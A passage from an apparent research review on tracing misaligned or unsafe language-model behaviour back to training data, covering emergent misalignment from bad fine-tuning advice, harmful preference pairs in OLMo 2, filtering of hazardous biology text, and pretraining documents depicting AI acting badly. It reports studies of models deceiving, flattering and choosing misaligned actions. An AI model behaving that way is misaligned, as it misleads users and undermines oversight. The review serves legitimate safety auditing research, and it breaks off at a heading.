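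The scores transferred only partly to other models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the work with Qwen and Llama models and compared the rankings. Rankings from two copies of the same model trained with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model still helped choose which examples to remove from OLMo's training set, but usually less than OLMo's own scores did. Models in the same family did not clearly agree more than models in different families.

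These models all learned from the same examples and all became misaligned, but the examples with the highest gradient scores differed between models. A small proxy model may therefore show that a dataset causes a behaviour without showing which documents are responsible. Some of the difference could come from errors in the gradient scores, since nobody has measured the true effect of each example.

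Emergent misalignment is also less uniform than these experiments suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to appear late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early often avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained the apparent cure. An auditor who changes the fine-tuning data has to check that the change did not also alter the number of steps or the style of the answers. Paulo and colleagues checked both. Repeating examples to keep the number of steps constant made almost no difference, and length predicted influence poorly.

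### Errors in OLMo 2's preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault that, unlike the deliberately included bad advice, arose by accident in the training of OLMo 2, an earlier open model. After ordinary fine-tuning, its developers trained it on 378,341 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The resulting model refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. On 120 such prompts, 7.63% of replies were harmful, up from close to zero before this preference training.

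To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri computed the difference in the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, between harmful and harmless replies to the test prompts. They ranked every training pair by how closely the difference in activations between its preferred and rejected replies pointed in the same direction. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the user had asked for something harmful and the reply that complied was the preferred one.

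They then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from the checkpoint before preference training, with 30,000 pairs removed or with the preferred and rejected replies switched.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Pairs chosen by activations | Pairs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.86% harmful | 6.67% harmful |
| Switched | 1.66% harmful | 4.96% harmful |

Removing the identified pairs cut the harmful rate by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. But switching random pairs cut it by 35%, so a good part of the 78% cut would probably have come from switching any pairs. Switching also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 72.5% to about 68%, while removal did no clear damage.

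It's hard to say how much these results would vary if the experiments were repeated. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave harmful rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. These rates differ by more than their stated margins of error, which account only for the choice of test prompts. The main effect is much larger than this variation, but smaller differences between methods may not be reliable.

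Xiao and Aranguri also had surprisingly good results with a simpler method. They asked a language model to rate how toxic each reply was, then removed the 3,000 pairs in which the preferred reply was rated most toxic relative to the rejected one. Removing these pairs, which made up under 1% of the data, lowered the harmful rate to 3.48%, better than their own method did with the same number of pairs. The replies came from 20 language models, and removing all the data from four that were over-represented among the suspect pairs lowered the rate to as little as 1.17%.

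The study is good evidence that auditing the later stages can work in practice. But it had three advantages that an auditor of pretraining data cannot count on: the developers had released the data and the checkpoints, comparing two checkpoints located the fault in one stage, and many of the responsible examples were visibly wrong.

### Forecasting misalignment by reading the data

If a person or a language model can recognise the harmful examples, retraining may be unnecessary. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can read a fine-tuning set and predict which kinds of misbehaviour it will cause. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. This gave them over 5,000 forecasting questions with known answers.

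The leading models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the misbehaviour appeared than to a random one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and these models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

A more structured forecaster reached 0.801. A language model first searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a report on any harmful patterns. A second step scores how strongly the data pushes towards the misbehaviour in question and, separately, towards misbehaviour of any kind. A logistic regression combines these two scores with how often that misbehaviour appeared in other fine-tuning runs and how often the target model showed it before fine-tuning. The test used only held-out datasets and models, and these models were stronger than those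 used to fit the regression.

On a balanced test set, the forecaster was right about 70% of the time. This may be accurate enough to decide which datasets need a closer look, but not to conclude that a dataset has no problem. The forecast also applies to the dataset as a whole. When Chen and colleagues used it to help choose individual examples to remove, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer simulated conversations was unclear.

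For datasets this small, forecasting may not be cheaper than fine-tuning, since training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples costs a few cents. Forecasting would save money with larger models and datasets, and it also lets a developer identify bad data without creating a misaligned model. But Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples. Two hundred examples are a reasonable sample of 1,000, but reading 200 documents out of a billion would almost certainly miss the few hundred responsible ones.

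### Why fine-tuning results do not clear the pretraining data

A behaviour may depend on particular data in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Suppose a model deceives users on 20% of prompts if it was pretrained on certain stories and fine-tuned on certain dialogues, and on 1% if either is missing. Removing either and retraining would lower the rate by 19 points. An auditor who repeats only the fine-tuning will find the dialogues but can't find the stories. Once the developer removes the dialogues, the model will appear fixed, but later fine-tuning on similar dialogues could bring the deception back.

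There are reasons to think that emergent misalignment works roughly like this. One hypothesis, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues, is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and later training brings out one of them and refines it into the assistant. Harmful fine-tuning might then bring out a different character. That would help explain why a few hundred pieces of bad career advice can change a model's answers about electrical safety or world politics, which it could hardly have learned directly from the advice. Researchers have also linked web documents to misaligned personas.

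*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the role of pretraining in a small artificial setting. It pretrained models on data in which the share of "misaligned" versions of some tasks ranged from 32.5% to 100%. It then trained all the models to do the tasks properly, and fine-tuned them for eight steps on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the misbehaviour spread further to other domains in models that had seen more misaligned data in pretraining. The ratio of its strength in other domains to its strength in the fine-tuned domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the share of misaligned data in pretraining made little difference.

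Other evidence is less favourable. Tice and colleagues found that changing what pretraining text says about AI systems did not reduce emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that a model may also forget its earlier safety training as it learns from new data. If that is the main cause, there may be no particular pretraining documents responsible for emergent misalignment. The small artificial experiment shows that pretraining can matter, but how much it contributes in ordinary language models is still uncertain.

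An auditor who finds no problem after fine-tuning may also be misled, because fine-tuning may only have hidden the problem on the prompts tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied ways of reducing emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless data into the harmful data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. The treated models answered the standard test questions well but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarises research which found that behaviours acquired in pretraining are harder to remove than those acquired later.

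### Why it matters when a model sees a document

Branch runs change the pretraining data only after the checkpoint. Suppose a forum's posts are spread evenly over the run and the model has picked up a habit from them by the halfway point. A branch that removes the forum from the last 9% of the run would probably leave the habit in place, so the forum would seem to have no effect on it. Removing the posts from the whole run might have prevented the habit.

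Estimates of influence suggest that a document's effect on the final model depends heavily on when it appears in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) tracked this in a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of the Pile. Documents from the first steps, when the parameters were changing fastest, had a very large influence. Influence then fell, because later data increasingly replaced the effects of earlier documents, and rose again near the end of the run. Retraining only the later stages would capture the influence of the final documents but miss that of the first ones.

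When an example matters most also depends on what the model is learning. In a small experiment, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) removed one training example, a dog, for a limited period starting at different points in training. Removing the dog helped the network learn about cats, most of all around step 6,000, when the example's estimated influence was highest. For learning about sparrows, the dog mattered most at a different time.

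Even the ranking of documents can change during a run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) ranked 1,000 examples by their contribution to training, using a late checkpoint as the reference. Using a checkpoint from step 140,000 instead barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.997), but using one from step 30,000 partly reversed it (correlation −0.55). Some of this reversal may come from the method, since four of the five periods it examined were after step 30,000. But the examples that contributed most also changed, from conversational text early in the run to technical text later.

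Two studies tested timing with actual pretraining runs. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. This data included refusals and harmful texts rewritten with warnings. Models that never received it trained only on safe text.

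All the models then had the same fine-tuning, followed by extra training on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety behaviour. With ordinary sampling of replies, the model that received safety data after the first 20% of pretraining was the safest. The model that received it from the start was less safe, although both trained on the same kinds of data for the remaining 480 billion tokens. The first fifth of pretraining therefore seems to have had a lasting effect, and branching from a late checkpoint could not have revealed it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models given safety data earlier also saw more of it, but seeing more did not consistently make them safer. They apparently trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the differences.

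Tice and colleagues ran the experiments closest to an auditor's branch runs. They generated documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in difficult situations, and mixed them in throughout pretraining, only during midtraining, or only during a final continuation of 1 billion tokens. The two late versions started from checkpoints of the unmodified model and used about a tenth as many of these synthetic documents. The models then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of written scenarios.

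Before fine-tuning and preference training, the documents had the largest effect when the model saw them last. Afterwards, the model that had seen documents about good behaviour throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had seen them only in the final continuation. For these documents, rerunning only the final continuation, which takes less compute, gave a result close to that of a full run.

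In experiments by Tice and colleagues, mixing documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before the later training, but after it, the model was less misaligned than the unmodified one. When the documents were added only late in pretraining, some of the models remained more misaligned after the later training. An auditor who relied on those late-stage runs would conclude that such documents make the finished model worse, while full runs would suggest the opposite. Each result comes from a single training run, so the reversal needs to be replicated. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress.

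Late data can have a large effect partly because of the learning rate. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compared schedules that lower the rate gradually over the whole run with schedules that hold it steady and then lower it sharply at the end. With mathematical text placed at the end, lowering the rate over only the last 10% of training made the text about 28 times as effective per token. An auditor therefore has to use the target run's schedule in the branch. Raising the learning rate at the checkpoint would exaggerate the effect of the documents that follow, unless the developer raised it there too, as Tice and colleagues did at the start of midtraining.

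An auditor can test the effect of earlier data by branching from an earlier checkpoint, but this saves less money. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a branch that starts 20% of the way through would cost about $44,000, compared with $55,000 for the whole run. To test whether the first 20% of the data determined a behaviour, the auditor has to retrain from the beginning.

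## Can the retraining runs be replaced by merged models or gradients?

Every method so far trains at least part of a model again for each choice of data. Researchers have tried to avoid these runs in two ways. Merging averages the parameters of models trained on different groups of data and uses the result in place of a model trained on a mixture of those groups. Gradient-based attribution uses derivatives of existing models to estimate the effect of removing a document. Both are approximations, and checking their accuracy requires some of the retraining they are meant to avoid.

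### How merging works

All the models start from one checkpoint with parameters Θ₀. One copy continues training on group 1, another on group 2, and so on, which gives k models with parameters Θ₁ to Θₖ. To imitate training on a mixture with shares α₁ to αₖ, one takes a weighted average of the parameters:

merged model = α₁Θ₁ + α₂Θ₂ + … + αₖΘₖ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ = 1

Merging models takes almost no compute, so k training runs provide a stand-in for a model trained on any mixture of the k groups. To see what would happen without group 3, an auditor sets its share, α₃, to zero, scales up the other shares and tests the merged model.

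*MergeMix* explains why averaging models trained separately on each group can approximate a model trained on the mixture. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on group j at the checkpoint, and η the learning rate. One training step on group j moves the parameters by −ηgⱼ. One step on the mixture moves them by −η(α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ), which is exactly the weighted average of the separate steps. Over many steps, the averaged model and the mixture-trained model diverge, because each step changes the gradients at the next. In a run on the mixture, what the model learns from one group affects what it later learns from another, and averaging separately trained models can't reproduce this interaction.

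An invented example with a single parameter, starting at 0, shows how the error from averaging models grows with training. Group A pulls the parameter towards 1, and group B pulls it towards −1 four times as hard. After brief training, the model trained on A is at 0.049 and the model trained on B is at −0.181. Their average is −0.066, close to the −0.071 reached by training on an equal mixture. If training continues until the parameters stop changing, the separate models reach 1 and −1, which average to 0, but the model trained on the mixture reaches −0.6.

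Merging is therefore reliable only if training moves the parameters a short way from the checkpoint. *Decouple Searching from Training*, whose method has the short name DeMix, measures this distance as

δ = Σ|Θ − Θ₀| / (Σ|Θ| + Σ|Θ₀|)

where the sums run over all parameters. The approximation requires δ to be much smaller than 1, and in its experiments δ was about 10%.

### How well merged models predict trained ones

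Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of using merged models to study training data in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*. They trained a 130-million-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, then trained 128 copies of it on different sets of academic papers, divided by field and year, for 1 billion tokens each. For 50 random pairs of sets, they averaged the parameters of the two models and compared the merged model with one trained on both sets.

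The comparison used *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. On nine kinds of text unlike the training data, the perplexities of merged and trained models had a correlation of 0.96. It was 0.95 for sets of three and 0.99 for pairs of Wikipedia topics. The correlation was lower on held-out text from the same academic papers, at 0.85 for pairs and 0.77 for sets of three.

Merging saves a lot of compute when there are many combinations to test. Training the 128 models took about 640 GPU-hours, and Na and colleagues calculate that training a model on each of the 8,128 possible pairs would take 81,280. The same 128 models can also be merged in any of the 341,376 possible sets of three.

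When the groups differ in size, the result depends on how the models are averaged. Na and colleagues split large fields into equal parts and trained a model on each part. They averaged the models either within each field first and then across fields, or all at once. The first method was better for pairs of academic fields (correlations of 0.98 and 0.85), but the second was better when they paired an academic field with a Wikipedia topic (0.99 and 0.81). An auditor with a new corpus would need some trained models to find out which method to use.

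*Decouple Searching from Training* put merging to a harder test, using benchmark scores and varying proportions. It used models of 1.7 billion parameters and seven groups of data: one of general text, three of mathematics and three of code. As a reference, it trained 96 models on random mixtures, for 50 billion tokens each. When each component model had trained on 30 billion tokens, the merged models' ranking of these mixtures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the reference ranking. With a similar amount of training in total, 112 separate short runs reached only 0.53, and they needed about six times as much training to match the merged models.

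The correlation varied widely between subjects. It was 0.98 for mathematics but 0.64 for general language. Among the best quarter of the mixtures, the average correlation fell to 0.59, and the correlation for general language fell to zero. Merged models were therefore useful for identifying poor mixtures but much less helpful for choosing between good ones. This is expected, because a correlation tends to be weaker when the values cover a narrower range.

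*MergeMix* reports an overall rank correlation of 0.92 between merged models and 12 complete midtraining runs. The correlation ranged from 0.72 for language tasks to 0.98 for knowledge tasks. With only 12 runs, the 95% interval for the overall correlation is roughly 0.7 to 0.98. The models had 8 billion parameters and used 1.4 billion of them for each token. The four component models needed only 5 billion tokens each because they started from a model already trained on 2 trillion.

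### Why a good ranking is not enough

An auditor usually needs the size of an effect as well as its direction. An appendix to *Decouple Searching from Training* shows how inaccurate merged estimates of size can be. It compares merged models with models trained on the same mixtures of one mathematics dataset and one code dataset. The table gives their scores on code after 30 billion tokens, when δ was 10.1%.

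| Share of mathematics / code | Merged model | Model trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| 40% / 60% | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| 60% / 40% | 19.6 | 29.5 |
| 80% / 20% | 15.4 | 25.1 |

In both columns, models with very little code data are worse at code. But as the share of code falls from 80% to 20%, the merged models lose about 15 points and the trained ones lose 6. An auditor relying on merging would think the code data mattered two and a half times as much as it did. After only 2 billion tokens, when δ was 3.1%, the merged models lost 5.5 points and the trained ones lost 4.8, so merging gave a nearly correct estimate.

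Shorter training makes merging more accurate, but it leaves less time for the behaviour to develop. The component models also need some common data. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, half of each component's training text was general data, and the average correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65 without it.

Setting a group's share to zero removes only the documents that come after the shared checkpoint, as in a branch run. Na and colleagues do not establish how much shared training the models need before one can average them. They also compared only mixtures with the same number of parts, whereas an auditor would often compare a corpus with the same corpus minus one part.

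Merging saves only about two thirds of the runs if the auditor just wants a linear surrogate. By the rule from *Olmix*, a regression on 24 groups needs 75 runs, while merging needs 24. Merging saves more for interactions, because the auditor can test any pair of groups without training again. However, it misses interactions that arise during training. If deception requires both certain stories and certain dialogues, a model trained on only the stories and another trained on only the dialogues might both be honest, and so might their average.

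None of this helps with single documents, because each document needs its own component model. The results in all three papers are also limited to perplexity or ordinary benchmarks, so it is still unknown whether a merged model flatters or deceives users as often as a trained one would.

### Estimating a datamodel from gradients

Gradients can provide a coefficient for every document. TRAK (Park et al.) estimates these coefficients by replacing the neural network with a much simpler model, for which statisticians already know how to estimate the effect of removing an example. The method has five steps.

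1. Take a trained network and approximate its output as a linear function of its parameters, near their final values. Training then looks like logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, in which the gradient of each example takes the place of its features.
2. Shorten the gradients. A network with 100 million parameters has 100 million numbers in each gradient, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix to get a few thousand. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which the next step uses.
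3. Apply the known formula for logistic regression to score every training example.
4. Repeat this with several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest, much as the L1 penalty does in a datamodel.

For query x and training example i, the score in step 3 is

score = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(x) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the query and the example, Φ is the table of all the training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the example's correct label. An example scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's, few other examples share that direction, and pᵢ is well below 1.

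For instance, suppose three training examples have gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query's gradient is (1, 1), and every pᵢ is 0.9. Then ΦᵀΦ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and the scores are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. The first two examples have the same gradient, so they split the 0.1 that the third gets alone.

Park and colleagues matched the accuracy of retraining-based datamodels on the image and text classifiers they tested, with over 100 times less computation on average. The datamodels in that comparison were fitted to a limited number of runs, and both methods leave much unexplained, with an LDS of about 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

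### Scoring a pretraining corpus

*DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) applied TRAK to a corpus large enough for pretraining. It divided C4, a collection of web pages, into about 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens and scored every piece with four models of 125 million parameters. By the usual rule, computing the roughly 870 million gradients this requires takes about 480 H100-hours, or $1,300, plus the cost of training the four models and shortening the gradients. A retraining-based datamodel for the same number of pieces could cost billions of dollars.

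The scores estimated how much each piece would help a model answer questions about a passage, answer trivia questions, and predict the last word of a text. Engstrom and colleagues then trained new models on the pieces with the best scores. Across 15 other benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this selection did about as well on average as a larger model trained with twice the computation on random pieces. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia and books did no better than choosing at random.

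Some of the best-scoring pieces would puzzle a human reader. For the questions about passages, they included an advertisement for leather sofas and a repetitive dictionary entry for "adventurer". An auditor who reads such pieces can't easily tell whether the method has found a real but surprising cause or made a mistake.

The success of the selection doesn't settle this, because selecting a useful set of documents is much easier than identifying particular ones. Suppose the scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with the documents' true effects, and both follow a normal distribution. The top 5% of documents by score would have an average true effect 0.2 standard deviations above that of all documents. Across millions of documents, that could noticeably improve a model. Yet about 42% of the selected documents would be worse than average, so a high score would give an auditor little reason to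 blame any one of them for a behaviour.

Gradient methods did much worse when compared directly with retraining. *MAGIC* removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions of TRAK and a similar method. On CIFAR-10, the correlations were at most about 0.25. For a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, the predictions were no better than guessing. The estimated effects were also the wrong order of magnitude. This test was harder for TRAK than TRAK's own test because it concerned one specific model, while TRAK estimates an average over seeds. But an auditor investigating a released model also needs to know how the data affected that specific model.

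### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* avoids most of these approximations. It predicts one specific model, with all randomness held fixed, and gives every training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is absent. The *metagradient* is the set of derivatives ∂f/∂wᵢ, where f is the output of the trained model. It describes how the output would change if training had given each example slightly more or less weight. To predict what would happen without a set of documents G, one extends this to a weight of zero:

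change in output ≈ − (sum of ∂f/∂wᵢ over the documents in G)

The calculation works backwards from the final model. At each training step, it loads the model from that point and the examples used in the step, computes how much each example's weight affected the final output, and passes the derivative back to the previous step. An example's influence therefore includes its effects on later steps.

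A run with two steps and one parameter shows the arithmetic. The parameter starts at 0. Example A moves it halfway to 1, to 0.5, and then example B moves it halfway to 2, to 1.25. Working backwards, we get a derivative of 0.75 for B, which is the distance B moved the parameter. A moved the parameter by 0.5, but the step on B halved that difference, so A's derivative is 0.25. These derivatives give the exact size of the change from removing either example alone. Adding them predicts a change of −1 from removing both, but the true change is −1.25, because the effect of each example depends on whether the other is present.

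*MAGIC* compared its predictions with the results from models retrained after removing a random 1% of the training data. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The predictions were also close to the actual values, which rank correlation doesn't measure. They became less accurate as more data was removed, with a clear decline at 20%.

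These are by far the best results for any substitute, but the method only works if someone has recorded the training run or can repeat it exactly, including the order of the documents. The output also has to be differentiable, so a developer can use the probability of a deceptive reply but not the share of sampled replies that a grader marks as deceptive.

The training must also be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the training examples' weights makes only a small change in the derivatives. Otherwise the effect of removing 1% of an example's weight gives no indication of the effect of removing all of it. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but there is often a similar one that is. A developer planning a new run can use the smoother procedure, but an auditor studying an existing model can't, because the results would explain a different model.

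As a simple remedy, *MAGIC* suggests training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The metagradient then doesn't capture the effect of the data used in those steps. Those steps are a tiny share of a long pretraining run, but some estimates suggest that documents seen at the start have an unusually large influence.

### The cost of a question

A metagradient for one question takes three to five times as much computation as the training run itself, but it gives a coefficient for every document. The table applies this range to the runs whose costs appear earlier.

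| Part of training covered | Cost of training | Cost of one question |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5,900 short examples, 7 billion parameters | $0.09 | under $0.50 |
| Midtraining on 50 billion tokens, 6.9 billion parameters | $5,000 | $15,000 to $25,000 |
| Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, 7 billion parameters | $160,000 | $480,000 to $800,000 |
| Grok 4 | $670 million | $2.0 billion to $3.4 billion |

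For the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied, a datamodel would cost roughly $300,000, while a metagradient could estimate a coefficient for every example for less than a dollar if the fine-tuning is smooth. Answering a question about a 7-billion-parameter model's whole pretraining run is expensive, but a large developer investigating a serious fault could afford it.

One pass is enough to find which documents raised the average probability of deception over a thousand prompts, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Finding this for each prompt separately would take a thousand passes.

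Sketching can reduce that number. It gives each prompt a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed outputs, and calculates the metagradient of the total. Multiplying the result by a prompt's sign gives that prompt's metagradient plus noise from the other prompts. The noise averages to zero over repeated passes with new signs, but halving it takes four times as many passes. Sketching methods from 2026 share passes between questions, but the language model in their tests had only 92 million parameters.

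Methods that need less compute also follow the training run but simplify the calculation at each step, so their errors can compound. If an approximation overstates by 0.1% how much of an effect survives each step, then after 1,000 steps the estimated effect of an early document is 2.7 times the true value. The results can also depend on the choice of reference checkpoint, and changing it partly reversed one 2026 ranking of pretraining examples.

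### Large and targeted removals

A high correlation for random removals of 1% of the training data is weak evidence about the removals an auditor cares about. A random 1% takes a little from every source and leaves almost all copies of every idea in place. An auditor wants to remove all the documents that might have caused a behaviour, which can change the model too much for a derivative to predict the effect well.

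Suppose that n training documents contain flattery, and that a model agrees with false claims at a rate of 0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/100)). The first documents raise the rate most, and later ones add little because the model has already learned the behavior. With 300 such documents, the rate is 38%.

| Documents removed | True fall in the rate | Fall predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (a random 1%) | 0.061 points | 0.060 points |
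| All 300 | 38 points | 6 points |

The derivative is almost perfect in the first row and more than six times too small in the second. An auditor relying on it would conclude that the documents explained a small part of the behaviour, when they explained all of it. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the corpus would predict a fall of about 27 points. This is also too low, but much closer, because the runs contained about 150 of the documents, not 300. Retraining-based surrogates still have an advantage for redundant documents because their runs cover data choices far from the original one, while a metagradient describes only small changes from it.

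The bad career advice was redundant in this way, since a random 5% of it had as much effect as all of it. Heo and colleagues' pairwise terms correct for some redundancy, but when hundreds of documents can replace each other, removing any two of them makes almost no difference.

An auditor who already suspects a particular set of documents has little reason to use a metagradient. Retraining once without those documents takes a third to a fifth as much compute and directly measures the effect of removing them. Metagradients are more useful for finding suspect documents, because retraining to test a billion documents one at a time would take too much compute.

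### Checking against retraining

The confirming run needs a control because, if the original training was not smooth, removing any documents at all may change the outcome about as much as a new seed would. The auditor should therefore also retrain without random sets of the same size, as Paulo and colleagues and Xiao and Aranguri did. Using several random sets shows how much the behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to the suspect documents.

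Testing whether a substitute works in general takes many more runs. The usual test retrains on about 100 subsets. If the method predicts an average over seeds, the test takes 200 runs with Vary and colleagues' correction. If the method predicts one specific model and the test holds all randomness fixed, one model per subset is enough. For Grok 4, 100 nearly complete runs would cost about $67 billion, so nobody will check a substitute this way on a frontier model.

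The test is affordable at smaller sizes. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, 100 retraining runs would cost about $23,000, and metagradients for 50 questions would add $35,000 to $58,000. The same test with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens would cost $3 million to $4 million. *MAGIC* tested its method on language models only in fine-tuning, and there appears to be no public test of this kind for pretraining from scratch, even at 1 billion parameters. Such a test should remove whole clusters of similar documents as well as random documents, and measure at least one behaviour that an auditor would investigate.

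## Which safety-relevant behaviours have been traced to pretraining data?

The most direct evidence that pretraining data causes a behaviour comes from pretraining the same model with and without that data. Researchers have done this for hazardous knowledge, misaligned choices and toxic language. In most of these comparisons, they chose the suspect text before training anything, whereas an auditor usually starts with only a behaviour and a corpus. The main exception is *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which searched a billion tokens of web text for the sources of toxic language and then retrained the model.

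Even a clear result from retraining can leave the cause uncertain. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) points out that a data change can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. For example, a filter aimed at stories about evil robots will also remove news and technical writing about AI. If the model then behaves better, removing the stories may not be the reason.

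### Hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing part of the training text would stop a model from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and searched for suspect documents with a list of 6,178 technical terms. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. A more selective filter removed these documents only if a small classifier also judged them to be about dangerous biology. In every version, they replaced the removed text with other text.

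They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, after dropping 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General benchmarks |
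|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the models could not compare the options, all four filtered versions scored close to chance. The versions differed from each other by less than 3 points on either test, while filtering lowered the scores by 6 to 12 points. So seed noise is unlikely to explain the drop, even though O'Brien and colleagues apparently trained each version only once.

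The knowledge also seems to be absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of papers about the same subjects. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Suppressed knowledge would probably have returned much sooner.

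This is strong evidence about the removed text as a whole, but the experiment doesn't show which documents mattered, and the stricter filter removed about 35 million in the main stage alone. The filter also had an unusual advantage, because its terms came from a collection that includes the papers used to write the test questions. An auditor investigating flattery or deception has no such collection.

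Each run took about 15,600 H100-hours, or $43,000 at the rental price used above. Testing 20 suspected groups one at a time would take 21 runs and cost about $0.9 million, without repeats.

### Text about AI systems

Knowledge may be easier to trace than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because such facts appear in only a small part of the corpus. They doubt it works for general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts.

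Tice and colleagues provide a partial counterexample, because filtering did change a general tendency in their experiments. They compared four models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For one model, they removed text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of documents in the main stage and 7.9% in midtraining. For two other models, they kept all the original text and added synthetic documents about bad or good behaviour throughout, which made up about 1% of the tokens.

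The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
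| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over fully to the new situations, while the documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over.

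A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance. The models also only chose between two written actions, which is much simpler than acting. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with other seeds, and their error bars reflect only variation in prompt wording. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be explained by differences between seeds, but the rise from 45% to 51% may not be.

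The results also show a problem for linear surrogates. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points, and adding documents about good behaviour lowered it by 36. A linear surrogate would predict that doing both lowers it by 50 points, from 45% to an impossible −5%. When Tice and colleagues did both, the rate was about the same as when they only added the documents.

The documents about good behaviour still helped after the models received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The effect of the documents about bad behaviour is harder to assess because it was small and reversed after the later training.

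### Toxic text

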